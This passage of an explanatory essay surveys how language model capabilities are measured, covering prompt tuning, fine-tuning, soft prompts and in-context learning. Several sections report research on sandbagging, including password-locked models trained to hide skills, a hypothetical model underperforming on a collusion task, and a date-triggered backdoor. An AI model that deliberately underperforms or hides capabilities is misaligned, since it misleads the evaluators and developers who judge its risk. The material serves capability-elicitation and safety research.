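In the first step, always picking the best prompt so far can leave the search stuck. Suppose one prompt for the film and restaurant reviews gets 80% overall but misses all the sarcastic ones, while another gets 70% and handles sarcasm well. A search that only revises the first prompt may never find what the second one does right. GEPA therefore records which prompts do best on each example. A prompt that leads on many examples is more likely to be picked, but one that leads on only a few can still be picked. On four tasks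 with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the program always picked the best prompt.

The tuned prompts are readable. One system in the paper answers questions that require facts from several documents. It searches using the question itself, summarises the results and then writes a second search query. The starting prompt for the second query only told the model to produce the field "query" from the fields "question" and "summary_1". The tuned prompt is about a page long. It explains that the first search has already used the question, that the second should look for what is still missing, and that repeating the question is wasteful. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

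A new colleague would have needed the same explanation. Part of tuning, then, is clearly stating a task that the original prompt left vague.

### What tuning adds on models from 2025

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model. They compared it with the untuned starting prompts and with MIPROv2, an earlier program that chooses instructions and solved examples together. HotpotQA's questions draw on several documents. HoVer tests whether a model can judge if documents support a claim, IFBench tests whether it follows precise instructions, and PUPA tests whether it can pass a request to another model without revealing private details. The other two tests cover mathematics. All scores are in percent.

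| Test | Qwen3 8B: untuned | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini: untuned | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
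| Average | 45.2 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

GEPA added 9.6 points on average for Qwen3 8B and 12.2 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Without HotpotQA, which had a vague starting prompt, the average gains would be 7.5 and 8.4 points, which is still substantial. The gain on IFBench with Qwen3 8B was under two points. AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, so ten points there correspond to three problems.

These gains are over simple instructions, so we can't tell from them how much GEPA would add to a decent five-shot prompt. MIPROv2 offers partial evidence, because Agrawal and colleagues also ran it on GPT-4.1 Mini without solved examples. On HotpotQA, it scored 38% when it could change only the instructions, the same as the untuned prompt, and 58% when it could also add examples. So examples can supply much of what the starting prompt lacked, though GEPA reached 69% without relying on them. On PUPA,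 adding examples lowered MIPROv2's score from 91.9% to 83.4%. Averaged over the six tests, examples added only 1.5 points.

Agrawal and colleagues note that earlier research had often found tuning the examples more effective than tuning the instructions. They attribute the opposite result in their own work mainly to newer models, which are better at following instructions and analysing their own mistakes, and partly to GEPA's design.

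Tuning can also lower scores. MIPROv2 lowered Qwen3 8B's score on three of the six tests, including a drop from 27.3% to 20.0% on AIME-2025. A variant of GEPA that merges successful prompts lowered the model's IFBench score from 36.9% to 28.2%. GEPA keeps the starting prompt in its pool, so the tuned prompt must have scored at least as well on the selection set. Someone measuring what a model can do should therefore run both prompts on the test questions.

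A search takes thousands of runs. For Qwen3 8B, GEPA's budget ranged from 1,839 runs on each mathematics test to 7,051 on HoVer, and averaged 3,936. In one run, the whole system processes one example, which can take several calls to the model. Rewriting the prompts takes further calls. GEPA used most of the runs to score new prompts on the selection set. By the time it had found its best prompt, it had used between 79 and 737 runs to get feedback for rewriting.

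This weakens the cost argument for a shared prompt. Searching for a separate prompt for every pairing of model and scenario in the HELM benchmark would take about five million runs at GEPA's average, less than a third of the queries HELM itself took. The comparison is rough, because a run can cost far more than a multiple-choice query. Labelled data may be the greater obstacle. A five-shot prompt needs five solved examples besides the test questions, while GEPA needs enough to fill two more sets, plus a scoring program, preferably one that outputs explanations with its scores. Brown and colleagues had objected to fine-tuning for similar reasons.

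Automatic search also answers part of nost's objection that a tuned prompt tests a person and a machine together. janus had predicted in reply that people would automate prompt tuning. In one of GEPA's experiments, Qwen3 8B both answered the questions and rewrote its own prompts, so the improvement didn't depend on a linguist or a more capable model. People still chose the examples and wrote the scoring program.

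Agrawal and colleagues also gave the prompts from that experiment, unchanged, to GPT-4.1 Mini. Its average rose from 53.0% to 62.0%, about three quarters of the gain from tuning on GPT-4.1 Mini directly. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from a clearer description of the task, which any competent model could use. However, when EleutherAI tested several older and smaller models from the GPT-3 and GPT-Neo families, it found essentially no correlation between models in which prompts worked best, so the choice of prompt could also affect how models rank.

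Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini are well behind the best models of 2026, which may gain less from a tuned prompt. Of the two, however, GPT-4.1 Mini started from a higher average and gained more, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

An experiment by Agrawal and colleagues gives more direct evidence that newer models can still fail because of a prompt. They reversed GEPA's goal so that it looked for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, do badly on AIME-2025. The prompt still had to contain everything needed to solve the problems. GEPA found one that mixed the ordinary instructions with trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. The model ended most replies by copying the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of giving an answer, and the scoring program marked those replies wrong. Few evaluators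 would write such a prompt by accident, so the experiment is little help in estimating how often ordinary prompts go wrong. But an evaluator who saw only the 10% would have badly underestimated the model's mathematical ability.

### When automatic search lost to people

Earlier attempts to automate the search were less successful. In *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2022) tested several methods on RoBERTa-large, a 330-million-parameter model that fills in missing words. The methods had 16 training examples for each possible label, and another 16 for choosing settings. AutoPrompt searched the model's vocabulary for tokens to replace a human-written template, and two other methods trained soft prompts. On average, none of the three matched human-written templates.

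The same experiments provide some support for tuning by hand. Logan and colleagues wrote one template per task by intuition and didn't revise it. Even when they fine-tuned the models' weights, these templates gave noticeably worse results than templates that earlier researchers had refined on held-out examples.

Logan and colleagues also tried WiC, the test of word meanings on which GPT-3 had scored at chance, but left it out of their results because every model, including those they had fine-tuned, scored close to chance. A better prompt for WiC may exist, particularly for a larger model, but failure across methods is at least weak evidence that the small models couldn't do the task.

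GEPA might succeed where AutoPrompt failed, for several reasons. AutoPrompt looks for individual tokens that raise the score, even if they don't make sense as a sentence. GEPA uses a language model to read the failed attempts and write ordinary instructions. A single error message can show that model what to fix, which a score alone can't. The model being prompted must also be able to follow a page of instructions. RoBERTa-large, which was trained to fill in blanks and has about one twenty-fourth as many parameters as Qwen3 8B, could hardly have used such a prompt.

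GEPA's results don't settle whether programs tune prompts better than people do, however. Logan and colleagues compared automatic search with templates that other researchers had already refined. Agrawal and colleagues started from deliberately simple prompts and compared GEPA mainly with other programs, so their gains don't show how it would do against a prompt that an expert had spent a week improving.

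## The case for training the model on the task

A base model is trained to predict how a text continues, and it still does this however much work goes into the prompt. nost argued in 2021 that prompting in general is therefore a poor test of capability, and that evaluators should train the model on the task instead.

To test whether a mouse can find its way through a maze, an experimenter puts food at the end so that the mouse has a reason to solve it. A language model gets no reward for a right answer, and repeating a careless writer's mistake may even be the better prediction. In nost's view, much of language modelling consists of working out which capabilities the current writer lacks.

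nost called tests that put food in the maze "ecological evaluation". (The name has little to do with "ecological validity", the usual term for how closely a test resembles real conditions.) In one version, researchers train the model on labelled examples of the task, such as reviews marked positive or negative. In another, they build an agent for a game that involves text and use the language model as the part that reads it. If understanding the text helps the agent to score points, training should lead it to draw on that understanding. In both versions, researchers can adjust all of the model's weights, or keep them fixed and train a small extra network, known as a head, that turns the model's internal vectors into an answer.

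Training also makes it easier to see what improves as models grow. A larger model tends to be better both at the task and at guessing from a prompt what the task is. nost complained that people credit the whole rise in few-shot scores to better ability at the task. Training gives every model a direct signal about what to do, so less of the difference between them comes from guessing. This is also a reason to give all models the same training before ranking them.

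One of nost's examples shows how an ordinary test that checks only a model's top answer can miss knowledge. OpenAI researchers had written that models with 100 million parameters think every American president is George Washington. nost gave several GPT-2 models a list of the presidents with their dates in office and looked at the probabilities they assigned to the start of each name. The smaller models gave the correct start a low probability, but it was often among their ten most probable tokens. This is weaker knowledge than being able to name the president, and nost left the analysis unfinished.

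### GPT-3 and a model 500 times smaller

The essay's main evidence was the GPT-3 paper's comparison of GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, with a fine-tuned BERT-Large. According to nost, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, which is some 500 times smaller. So either GPT-3 was capable of far more than its few-shot scores indicated, or making a model 500 times larger had added hardly any intelligence.

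Brown and colleagues' results on the eight SuperGLUE tasks only partly support this. The table gives scores in percent, averaged where a task has two measures of success.

| Task | What the model has to do | GPT-3, few-shot | BERT-Large, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect | 92.0 | 70.6 |
| ReCoRD | Fill a gap in a statement about a news story | 90.7 | 71.7 |
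| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 80.1 | 64.6 |
| MultiRC | Find all correct answers to a question about a text | 53.0 | 47.1 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a text | 76.4 | 77.4 |
| RTE | Decide whether one text implies another | 69.0 | 71.7 |
| CB | Judge whether a writer is committed to a claim | 63.8 | 79.7 |
| WiC | Tell whether a word has the same meaning twice | 49.4 | 69.6 |

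The averages are close, but the two models were at least 15 points apart on five of the eight tasks. GPT-3 was far ahead on three of those without training on them, so its size evidently helped. It was far behind on the other two, CB and WiC.

nost blamed the WiC score on the prompt, but there are other possible explanations. BERT-Large can use the text on both sides of each word, while GPT-3 reads from left to right, and Brown and colleagues suspected that this put GPT-3 at a disadvantage when it had to compare two passages. BERT-Large had also learned from far more data. nost played this down, pointing out that some of the tasks come with only a few hundred training examples.

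However, the amount of training data seems to matter a good deal on WiC, since the models that Logan and colleagues fine-tuned with 16 examples per label scored close to chance. Much of the ability behind BERT-Large's 69.6% may therefore have come from the WiC training set rather than from pretraining.

### Training a soft prompt

In July 2021, nost wrote that no one knew what GPT-3 was really capable of. That November, nost withdrew this claim in a correction, and described a March paper on a method called P-tuning as an ecological evaluation that made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE.

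P-tuning belongs to the family of methods that train soft prompts. In the simplest of these, given k trainable vectors v₁, …, vₖ and labelled examples, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, training looks for the values of the vectors that minimise

L(v₁, …, vₖ) = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | v₁, …, vₖ, xᵢ)

This quantity, the loss, falls as the model assigns more probability to the correct answers. At each step, the training program runs the model on some of the examples, then works backwards through the model's layers to calculate how a small change in each number in the vectors would affect the loss. It then adjusts those numbers slightly to lower the loss. The calculation uses all of the model's weights, but the program doesn't change them.

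A soft prompt is tiny compared with the model. If k is 20 and each vector has 4,096 numbers, training adjusts 81,920 numbers, which is about 0.001% of the number of weights in a seven-billion-weight model.

The P-tuning result suggests that GPT models had done badly on such tasks partly because of their prompts, not only because they read from left to right. But nost knew of no similar result for a model as large as GPT-3, so it remained unclear how much GPT-3's scores understated its abilities.

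nost attributed to purists the worry that fine-tuning might give the model a new capability. Keeping the weights fixed also partly addresses this worry, but a soft prompt might still produce behaviour that no user could get by typing.

### Whether training can miss a capability

A commenter under the essay asked why training should be a more reliable test, since a particular training method might also fail to bring out a capability the model has, and so underestimate the model just as a prompt can. The commenter also asked whether nost meant only that training underestimates the model less.

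nost agreed that training, like every other test of ability, gives only a lower bound. What sets training apart, according to the reply, is that it includes an optimisation process, which would be "leaving money on the table" if a useful capability were present and went unused.

Training has a real advantage over a five-shot prompt that fails to bring out a capability, because it keeps changing the model in whatever direction raises its score, while the prompted test does nothing to improve the model. But an optimiser moves in small steps from wherever the model starts, so it can easily settle on a poor solution or run out of examples before it finds a good one. The soft prompts that Logan and colleagues tested did worse on average than human-written templates, so people writing by intuition apparently found something that the optimiser had missed.

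A lower bound is also not enough for some purposes. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses developers who need an upper bound to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. To use the score after training as an upper bound, a developer would have to argue for three claims, each of which can be false: that a model which underperforms on the test questions would also underperform on the training questions, that the training signal penalises this, and that training then removes it.

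Training a model on human demonstrations rewards it for imitating people rather than for solving the task. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as the human participants did. A model that learns to imitate the human solutions might do worse than it would with its own methods, even if the optimiser fully achieves the training objective.

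Reinforcement learning can reward results instead, but only if someone can recognise a good result. If the model can do things that its human graders can't properly judge, training may teach it to exploit their errors.

Having too few tasks can also make the results misleading. Redwood Research imagines a developer who has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. Suppose the model deliberately underperforms (sandbags), but only on the task of colluding with other models. If that task is in the test set, training never penalises the sandbagging, and the model's low score understates its ability.

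### Models with a capability that researchers had hidden

With an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain which capabilities a test has missed. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding some capabilities themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the good answers without the password. Because they could see how well each model answered with the password, they could tell how much they had recovered.

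The main experiments used programming problems, mathematics problems, explanations of the mistake in a piece of code, and MMLU questions. The models with hidden capabilities had about seven billion parameters. On every task except MMLU, the weak model they imitated was Pythia-1B, which has about one billion parameters.

Every MMLU prompt included a correctly solved example, so the model had learned to answer badly despite seeing one. Testing it with this one-shot prompt but without the password would have measured roughly the weak model's ability.

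When the answers were long, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because an answer letter contains much less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. A model could hardly learn to program from one solved problem, so training must have brought out an ability it already had.

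Training also recovered performance on problems unlike the ones in the demonstrations. Training on one area of mathematics recovered performance in the others. When Greenblatt and colleagues hid programming and mathematics abilities in the same model, training on demonstrations of one helped recover the other, even if each had its own password. On MMLU, the benefit depended more on which subjects the demonstrations covered.

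When the demonstrations were poor, coming from the weaker Llama 7B, the trained models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own level with the password, and adding more demonstrations didn't fix this. On the explanations of coding mistakes, a large gap remained even with good demonstrations, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well. Oddly, training on the weak model's answers slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks. Some of the recovery may therefore come from further training disturbing whatever keeps the capability hidden, whether or not the examples are good.

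The researchers also tried training without good demonstrations, for cases where an evaluator can recognise a correct answer but can't write one. In one method, called expert iteration, the model answered 640 problems, a program marked the answers, and the model trained on the best 64. They repeated this 50 times, for a total of 32,000 answers.

This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining mistakes. It worked less well on mathematics, where the model initially imitated Pythia-1B, which hardly ever solves such problems. If the model solved 1% of them, for instance, a round would produce about six correct answers, and the other 58 answers in the training batch would be wrong.

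The mathematics result is a counterexample to nost's reply. The password proved that the model had the capability, and training rewarded every correct answer, but the model seldom produced one during training, so there was little to reinforce.

A hidden capability of this kind may still be unusually easy to recover. Fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially, so the researchers checked whether the hiding was superficial too. In a toy task with very small models, they compared hiding a capability by fine-tuning with hiding it throughout training. Recovering the capability took two to four times as much data when it had been hidden throughout training, though still not much. But their larger models had also been specially trained to do the tasks well, which may have made the good answers easier to recover than an ordinary hidden capability would be.

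*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also reports positive results from training, in experiments with a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It raises a similar concern that capabilities may be easier to elicit from a password-locked model than from one that underperforms because of goals it has developed or its own reasoning.

None of this shows that training beats a well-tuned prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues hadn't tried to make their models resistant to clever prompts, and considered the models a poor test of prompting. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), writing the start of the model's reply partly recovered a password-locked capability without demonstrations or training.

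### What it means to have a capability

We can say that training revealed a capability in a password-locked model, because somebody had already put it there. For other models, whether training revealed a capability or taught it depends partly on what we mean by having a capability.

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well on a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is unreasonable if it effectively supplies the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt may ask the model to translate a French word as a professional translator would, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. By this definition, a model does not possess a capability that only fine-tuning can bring out, even if the fine-tuning is easy.

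*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) is stricter. It requires good average performance over a range of prompts, with little sensitivity to small changes in wording. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (usually altering the model's internal activity as it runs) can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training. On this definition, nost's test could never reveal a capability that prompting and steering had missed, because anything that appeared only after training would count as new. The definition correctly classifies a password-locked model, but only someone who knew the password or found another way to unlock it could apply the definition.

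*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes another option, which is to look for the capability in the model's internal computations. A model could then count as capable of addition if it contains a circuit that can add, even one that is never active. This would include capabilities that no prompt elicits, though someone would have to find the circuit.

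In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin give the account closest to nost's argument. They say a model has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", a definition they adapted from accounts of human ability. A sleeping pianist can still play the piano in this sense, because she would succeed if she tried. Similarly, a language model that continues a French sentence with more French may still be able to translate it. It is hard to say what trying could mean for a language model, and their paper mainly aims to make this precise.

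Harding and Sharadin identify a language model by its architecture and parameters, and treat everything else, such as the method for sampling tokens, as background conditions of the test. By this definition, a soft prompt tests the original model under unusual conditions, because the model's parameters stay the same. Fine-tuning produces a different model, whose success is only indirect evidence about the original.

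nost doubted that this distinction matters in practice. Researchers had matched the results of full fine-tuning by adjusting only a model's bias terms, which are constants that its layers add to their results. nost thought of this as making patterns that the model could already recognise more or less prominent. That is plausible, but even a small change to the weights can teach a model something simple. Redwood Research suggests that training could probably get even GPT-2 to misbehave whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. If a developer trained a model to do this and then tested whether it could, a success would reveal little about the model before training.

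A developer can reduce the risk that training teaches the model the capability being measured by making the training tasks less like the test tasks. But if the tasks differ too much, a model might underperform only on the test, and training could not correct this. It is therefore hard to rule out both that training taught the capability and that it failed to bring out one the model already had.

The amount of information the training supplied, which can be measured in bits, is a useful clue to whether the model already had the ability. Training on one demonstration was often enough to restore programming in a password-locked model, which strongly suggests that the model could already program. It is much less clear how well BERT-Large could distinguish word meanings before it was trained on the whole WiC training set.

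### Reporting the effort behind a negative result

Neither prompting nor training can prove that a capability is absent, so a claim that a model "cannot" do something is incomplete unless it includes how hard the evaluators tried. The number of attempts is the easiest part of that effort to report. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) classifies problems by how likely a model is to solve them within a limited computing budget, separating those that are practically impossible for it from those it solves reliably.

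The number of attempts limits what an evaluator can conclude. Suppose a model fails the same problem 128 times. If its true success rate were 2.3%, it would have about a 5% chance of failing every time (0.977¹²⁸ ≈ 0.05), so evaluators could conclude only that the rate is probably below 2.3% with the prompt they used. This may be reassuring if a user would try only once. But a model with a 1% success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, which matters if an attacker can make that many and recognise the one that worked.

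Evaluators who train the model also need to report where the demonstrations came from. In its 2024 evaluation of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, including biological and cyber ones, Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their results with Llama 7B weaken the conclusions one can draw from that evaluation, since a model trained on a weaker model's answers may still perform well below its best.

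Evaluators sometimes state such limits openly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested whether a team of investigators could detect underperforming models, and says that ten models and one team are too few to estimate a detection rate. Several techniques looked promising after the exercise, but the researchers who tried them already knew which models were underperforming. The paper therefore doesn't treat these results as strong evidence that the team could have succeeded under realistic conditions.

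Redwood Research proposes comparing the evaluators' effort with that of the people who might misuse the model. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who would try, and are likely to be more skilled. If the contractors can't get the model to help with an attack, the terrorists probably can't either, at least with the methods available at the time.

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the test as methods improve and restrict the model if the result changes. It can't restrict the model once it has published the weights, and Redwood Research doubts that any group of testers could stand in for the entire machine-learning research community.

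## Whether examples teach a task or identify it

Although one translated sentence can't teach anyone French, a single example in the prompt gave a GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights more than half of the improvement in French-to-English translation that 64 examples did. For a model about half that size, one example gave more than three quarters of the improvement. These comparisons use figures that Reynolds and McDonell quote from the GPT-3 paper.

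The models must have known most of this French already. The example probably helped by showing that the prompt was asking for an English translation. This is task identification, or working out from the prompt which task is wanted. Task learning means picking up something from the examples that the model didn't know before, such as a new rule for labelling reviews. If examples mainly identify the task, a few-shot score depends on both how well a model works out what to do and how well it can do it.

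### Two biases in opposite directions

nost drew two consequences from this mixture and called both of them "guess-what-I-mean bias". A single model looks worse than it is, because it may be perfectly capable of the task and still misread the prompt. On WiC, the test of word meanings, one user reported closing about half of the gap between GPT-3 and fine-tuned models just by rewriting the prompt. The gain from making models larger, on the other hand, looks bigger than it is, because some of it comes from better guessing.

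Invented numbers show both effects. Let r be the probability that a model identifies the task, s the probability that it then answers correctly, and g the probability that it gets the answer right despite having misidentified the task. Then

score = r·s + (1 − r)·g

Assume a model always scores zero when it misidentifies the task, so g = 0. A small model that identifies the task 60% of the time, and succeeds 90% of the time when it does, scores 54%. A large model with the same skill that identifies the task 95% of the time scores 85.5%. The scores understate the small model's skill by 36 points and the large model's by 4.5. Anyone comparing them would think the large model was much better at the task.

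Assuming g = 0 is reasonable for translation, since a model that continues in French gets almost no credit. It is wrong for a test that compares the probabilities of two answer words, because a model that fails to identify the task would still be right about half the time. With g = 0.5, the two models score 74% and 88%, and the gap shrinks from 31.5 points to 14.

We can't tell from a score alone which part is weak. A model that identifies the task 90% of the time, but then succeeds at it only 60% of the time, also scores 54%. A perfectly clear prompt would raise its score to 60%, while the small model in the example would rise to 90%.

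### When the model doesn't attempt the translation

janus suspected that GPT-3's low zero-shot translation scores came from a mixture like this. In a passage from *Language models are 0-shot interpreters* that nost quotes, janus describes trying to replicate OpenAI's results and finding that many of the failures contained no attempt at a translation. GPT-3 would output a line break, repeat the French phrase or write a different French phrase.

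BLEU scores such outputs close to zero, and the published scores were averages over a large dataset. If we treat BLEU as a simple average over sentences, a model that scores 20 on every sentence gets the same average as one that scores 40 on half of them and leaves the rest blank. janus guessed that GPT-3 was closer to the second kind of model, and that a poor zero-shot prompt made it less likely to attempt a translation without making its attempts any worse. According to nost, janus then ran an experiment that seemed to confirm this.

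janus's essay built on the translation tests of Reynolds and McDonell, in which the value of examples depended on the layout. With the GPT-3 paper's format, ten examples raised the score by 9.2 points on both Babbage and Curie. With the simple labels "French:" and "English:", they added less than one point. The examples seem to have been useful mainly because the original prompt was unclear.

Reynolds and McDonell concluded that examples usually help GPT-3 locate a task it has already learned. Unlike fine-tuning, a few-shot prompt presents its examples as one continuous text, so GPT-3 could continue a single example as if it were the start of a story. This is less likely if the prompt includes more examples or context showing that the examples are independent of each other.

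The examples may have done more than identify the task, because OpenAI's score with 64 examples was still higher than any of their scores. Some of that gap may come from style, since a translation gets a higher BLEU score for using the same words as the reference, and 64 examples can show a good deal about how the reference translators wrote.

Experiments with PaLM, a large language model from Google, suggest that the ability to translate comes partly from the many sentences that happened to appear alongside their translations in its training text. When researchers removed the pairs they could detect and trained a model with one billion weights on the rest, its average score for translating major languages into English fell by 7.4 BLEU with no examples in the prompt and by 5.9 with five. The examples therefore made up for only a small part of the loss. For a model with eight billion weights,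 the loss was smaller, at two to three points in several settings.

A few examples can nevertheless be enough for a model to translate well if it knows both languages. Garcia, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of few-shot learning for machine translation*, trained a model on text in several languages without pairing sentences with their translations. With five high-quality translations in the prompt, it beat the best system on an English–Chinese news task from WMT, an annual translation competition. Five sentence pairs contain far too few words to teach either language.

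If examples identify the task, the wording around them should matter less, because the model no longer needs a description. *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model* (2023) reports this effect for the open model BLOOM and cites a similar finding for PaLM. Curie's scores with the two layouts, however, were still 5.5 points apart when both had ten examples.

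### What "meta-learning" meant in the GPT-3 paper

Brown and colleagues described GPT-3's use of examples as meta-learning, a term that usually means learning how to learn. In their account, training is the outer loop, which changes the model's weights and develops a broad set of skills. In the inner loop, which they call in-context learning, the trained model reads a prompt and adapts to the task with its weights unchanged.

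Although this sounds like a claim that GPT-3 learns new tasks from its prompt, a footnote says that the terms are "intended to remain agnostic" about whether the model learns a task from scratch or recognises a pattern from training. nost called the definition admirably precise but almost tautologous, since any mechanism that makes extra examples help would count. nost thought the wording still encouraged casual readers to believe that very large models had a new ability to learn on the fly.

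The paper found that examples often helped larger models more. Under the footnote's definition of meta-learning, this could just mean that examples are a better way of telling a large model what to do.

janus found that larger models also understood the request better without examples. Compared with a control prompt that said nothing about the task, a zero-shot prompt gave larger models a greater share of their eventual few-shot score, and the examples contributed a smaller share. nost likened the GPT-3 paper's emphasis to praising a friend's sharp hearing because, whenever she misses what you say, she always catches it the second time.

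### Examples with random or wrong labels

Researchers can test whether a model learns from its examples by tampering with the labels. Here are the five reviews from the sentiment prompt with four sets of labels:

| Review | Correct | Random | Reversed | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. | negative | negative | positive | 1 |
| Best concert I have been to in years. | positive | negative | negative | 0 |
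| The zip broke on the second day. | negative | positive | positive | 1 |
| My daughter has read it four times. | positive | positive | negative | 0 |
| Worth every penny. | positive | negative | negative | 0 |

Examples with random labels still show that the inputs are reviews and that the answer should be "positive" or "negative", but they don't reliably show which reviews should get which label. So a model that does well with them must have learned that in training. With reversed labels, a model that learned the rule in the prompt would label favorable reviews negative, and its score against the true labels would fall. Abstract labels such as 0 and 1 have no obvious connection to the reviews, so the model has to work out what they mean from the examples.

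Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested random labels in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* on six language models, ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and usually put 16 examples in the prompt. They scored each model in two ways, by the probability of each label given the input and by the probability of the input given each label.

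When Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, scores fell by zero to five points in nearly all cases. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. The drop stayed small when they changed the number of examples or used templates written by hand for each dataset.

Some of these small drops are not very informative, however, because several models did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets when scored by the probability of the label. Random labels can't much lower the accuracy of a model that is already guessing. Cost also limited the tests of GPT-3 and one other large model to six datasets.

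The results are more striking when every label is wrong. Min and colleagues tested this on nine datasets with two models, GPT-J and MetaICL. GPT-J is a base model with six billion weights, and MetaICL is a smaller model with extra training on tasks presented as examples. MetaICL kept 92% of the benefit of correct examples on classification and all of it on multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% on multiple choice.

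GPT-J's performance on classification, by contrast, fell by almost 10%. We would expect this drop if GPT-J learned from the examples, because their labels were wrong. Even so, it did better with wrong labels than with no examples.

Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the prompt to see how the examples helped. When they replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label. The examples therefore seem to have helped by showing the kind of text and the possible answers, which both help identify the task.

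Performance also barely improved beyond eight examples. Min and colleagues suggested that a model can infer the format and the possible answers from a few examples, and that more would mainly help it learn which answer goes with which input.

### Labels that the model has to learn

Most of Min and colleagues' evidence came from models with at most 13 billion weights. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, also tested larger models and got different results. They used base models of GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion weights) and of Meta's OPT (350 million to 66 billion) and LLaMA (7 billion to 65 billion).

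On 16 classification datasets, they compared correct labels and random labels with abstract ones, usually numbers. The prompts with abstract labels did not describe the task. Numbers can still have associations from training (0 tends to be associated with negative), so the team reassigned them to the classes for each test question.

Even the smallest models scored above chance when the examples had random labels. With eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 model scored about ten points above chance and the smallest OPT model about five. Larger models and longer prompts made little difference to these scores.

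With abstract labels, by contrast, small models did about equally badly regardless of the number of examples, while the largest models improved steeply as the researchers added more. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B did as well with abstract labels as with correct ordinary ones. LLaMA-65B still did worse with abstract labels, but it also improved with more examples. The large models evidently learned from the prompt what the labels meant.

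The improvement with size was steeper for sentiment than for natural language inference, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentiment task left the models little to learn. There are only two ways to assign 0 and 1 to positive and negative reviews, so a model that can already classify sentiment needs just one bit of information once it has identified that the labels track sentiment. A model that is weak at inference has much more to learn. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that large models may be connecting the examples to concepts from training, which one could describe as a more advanced kind of task recognition.

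*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested reversed and unrelated labels, mainly on models whose weights are not public. Pan and colleagues describe its results as similar to their own, which suggests that the ability to learn unusual labels grows with size in other models too.

This complicates nost's second bias. Pan and colleagues found that scores with random labels stayed largely flat as models got larger, whereas we might expect them to rise if larger models were better at identifying the task. One possible explanation is that larger models also rely more on the labels, so random ones mislead them more, which offsets any improvement in identifying the task. Another is that classification tasks are fairly easy to recognise from a list of examples. Task identification might improve more with size on zero-shot translation, where janus found that GPT-3 often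 didn't attempt the task.

The balance between the two abilities can also shift during training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that task recognition and task learning compete during pre-training, and that few-shot performance tended to be worse when the competition was stronger. By combining the two abilities adaptively, they got two small models to outperform one more than twice as large. Developers who use few-shot tests to track a model's progress could therefore see a flat score when one ability has improved and the other has declined.

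### Which tasks a model can learn from a prompt

Identification is the better explanation when the examples don't contain what the model needs for the test question. GPT-3's score on WebQuestions, a set of trivia questions, nearly tripled with examples, but the answers to a few dozen other questions couldn't have supplied many of the facts it needed. nost made the same point about grammar and common sense, which a model could plausibly learn from much of the internet but not from 10 to 100 examples.

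Many tasks fall in between. When GPT-3 had to remove random symbols from a word, its score rose with more examples, and a written description of the task also helped. The description can't have taught GPT-3 English spelling, so part of the benefit must have come from making the task clear. But the examples may also have helped it learn an unfamiliar way of manipulating letters.

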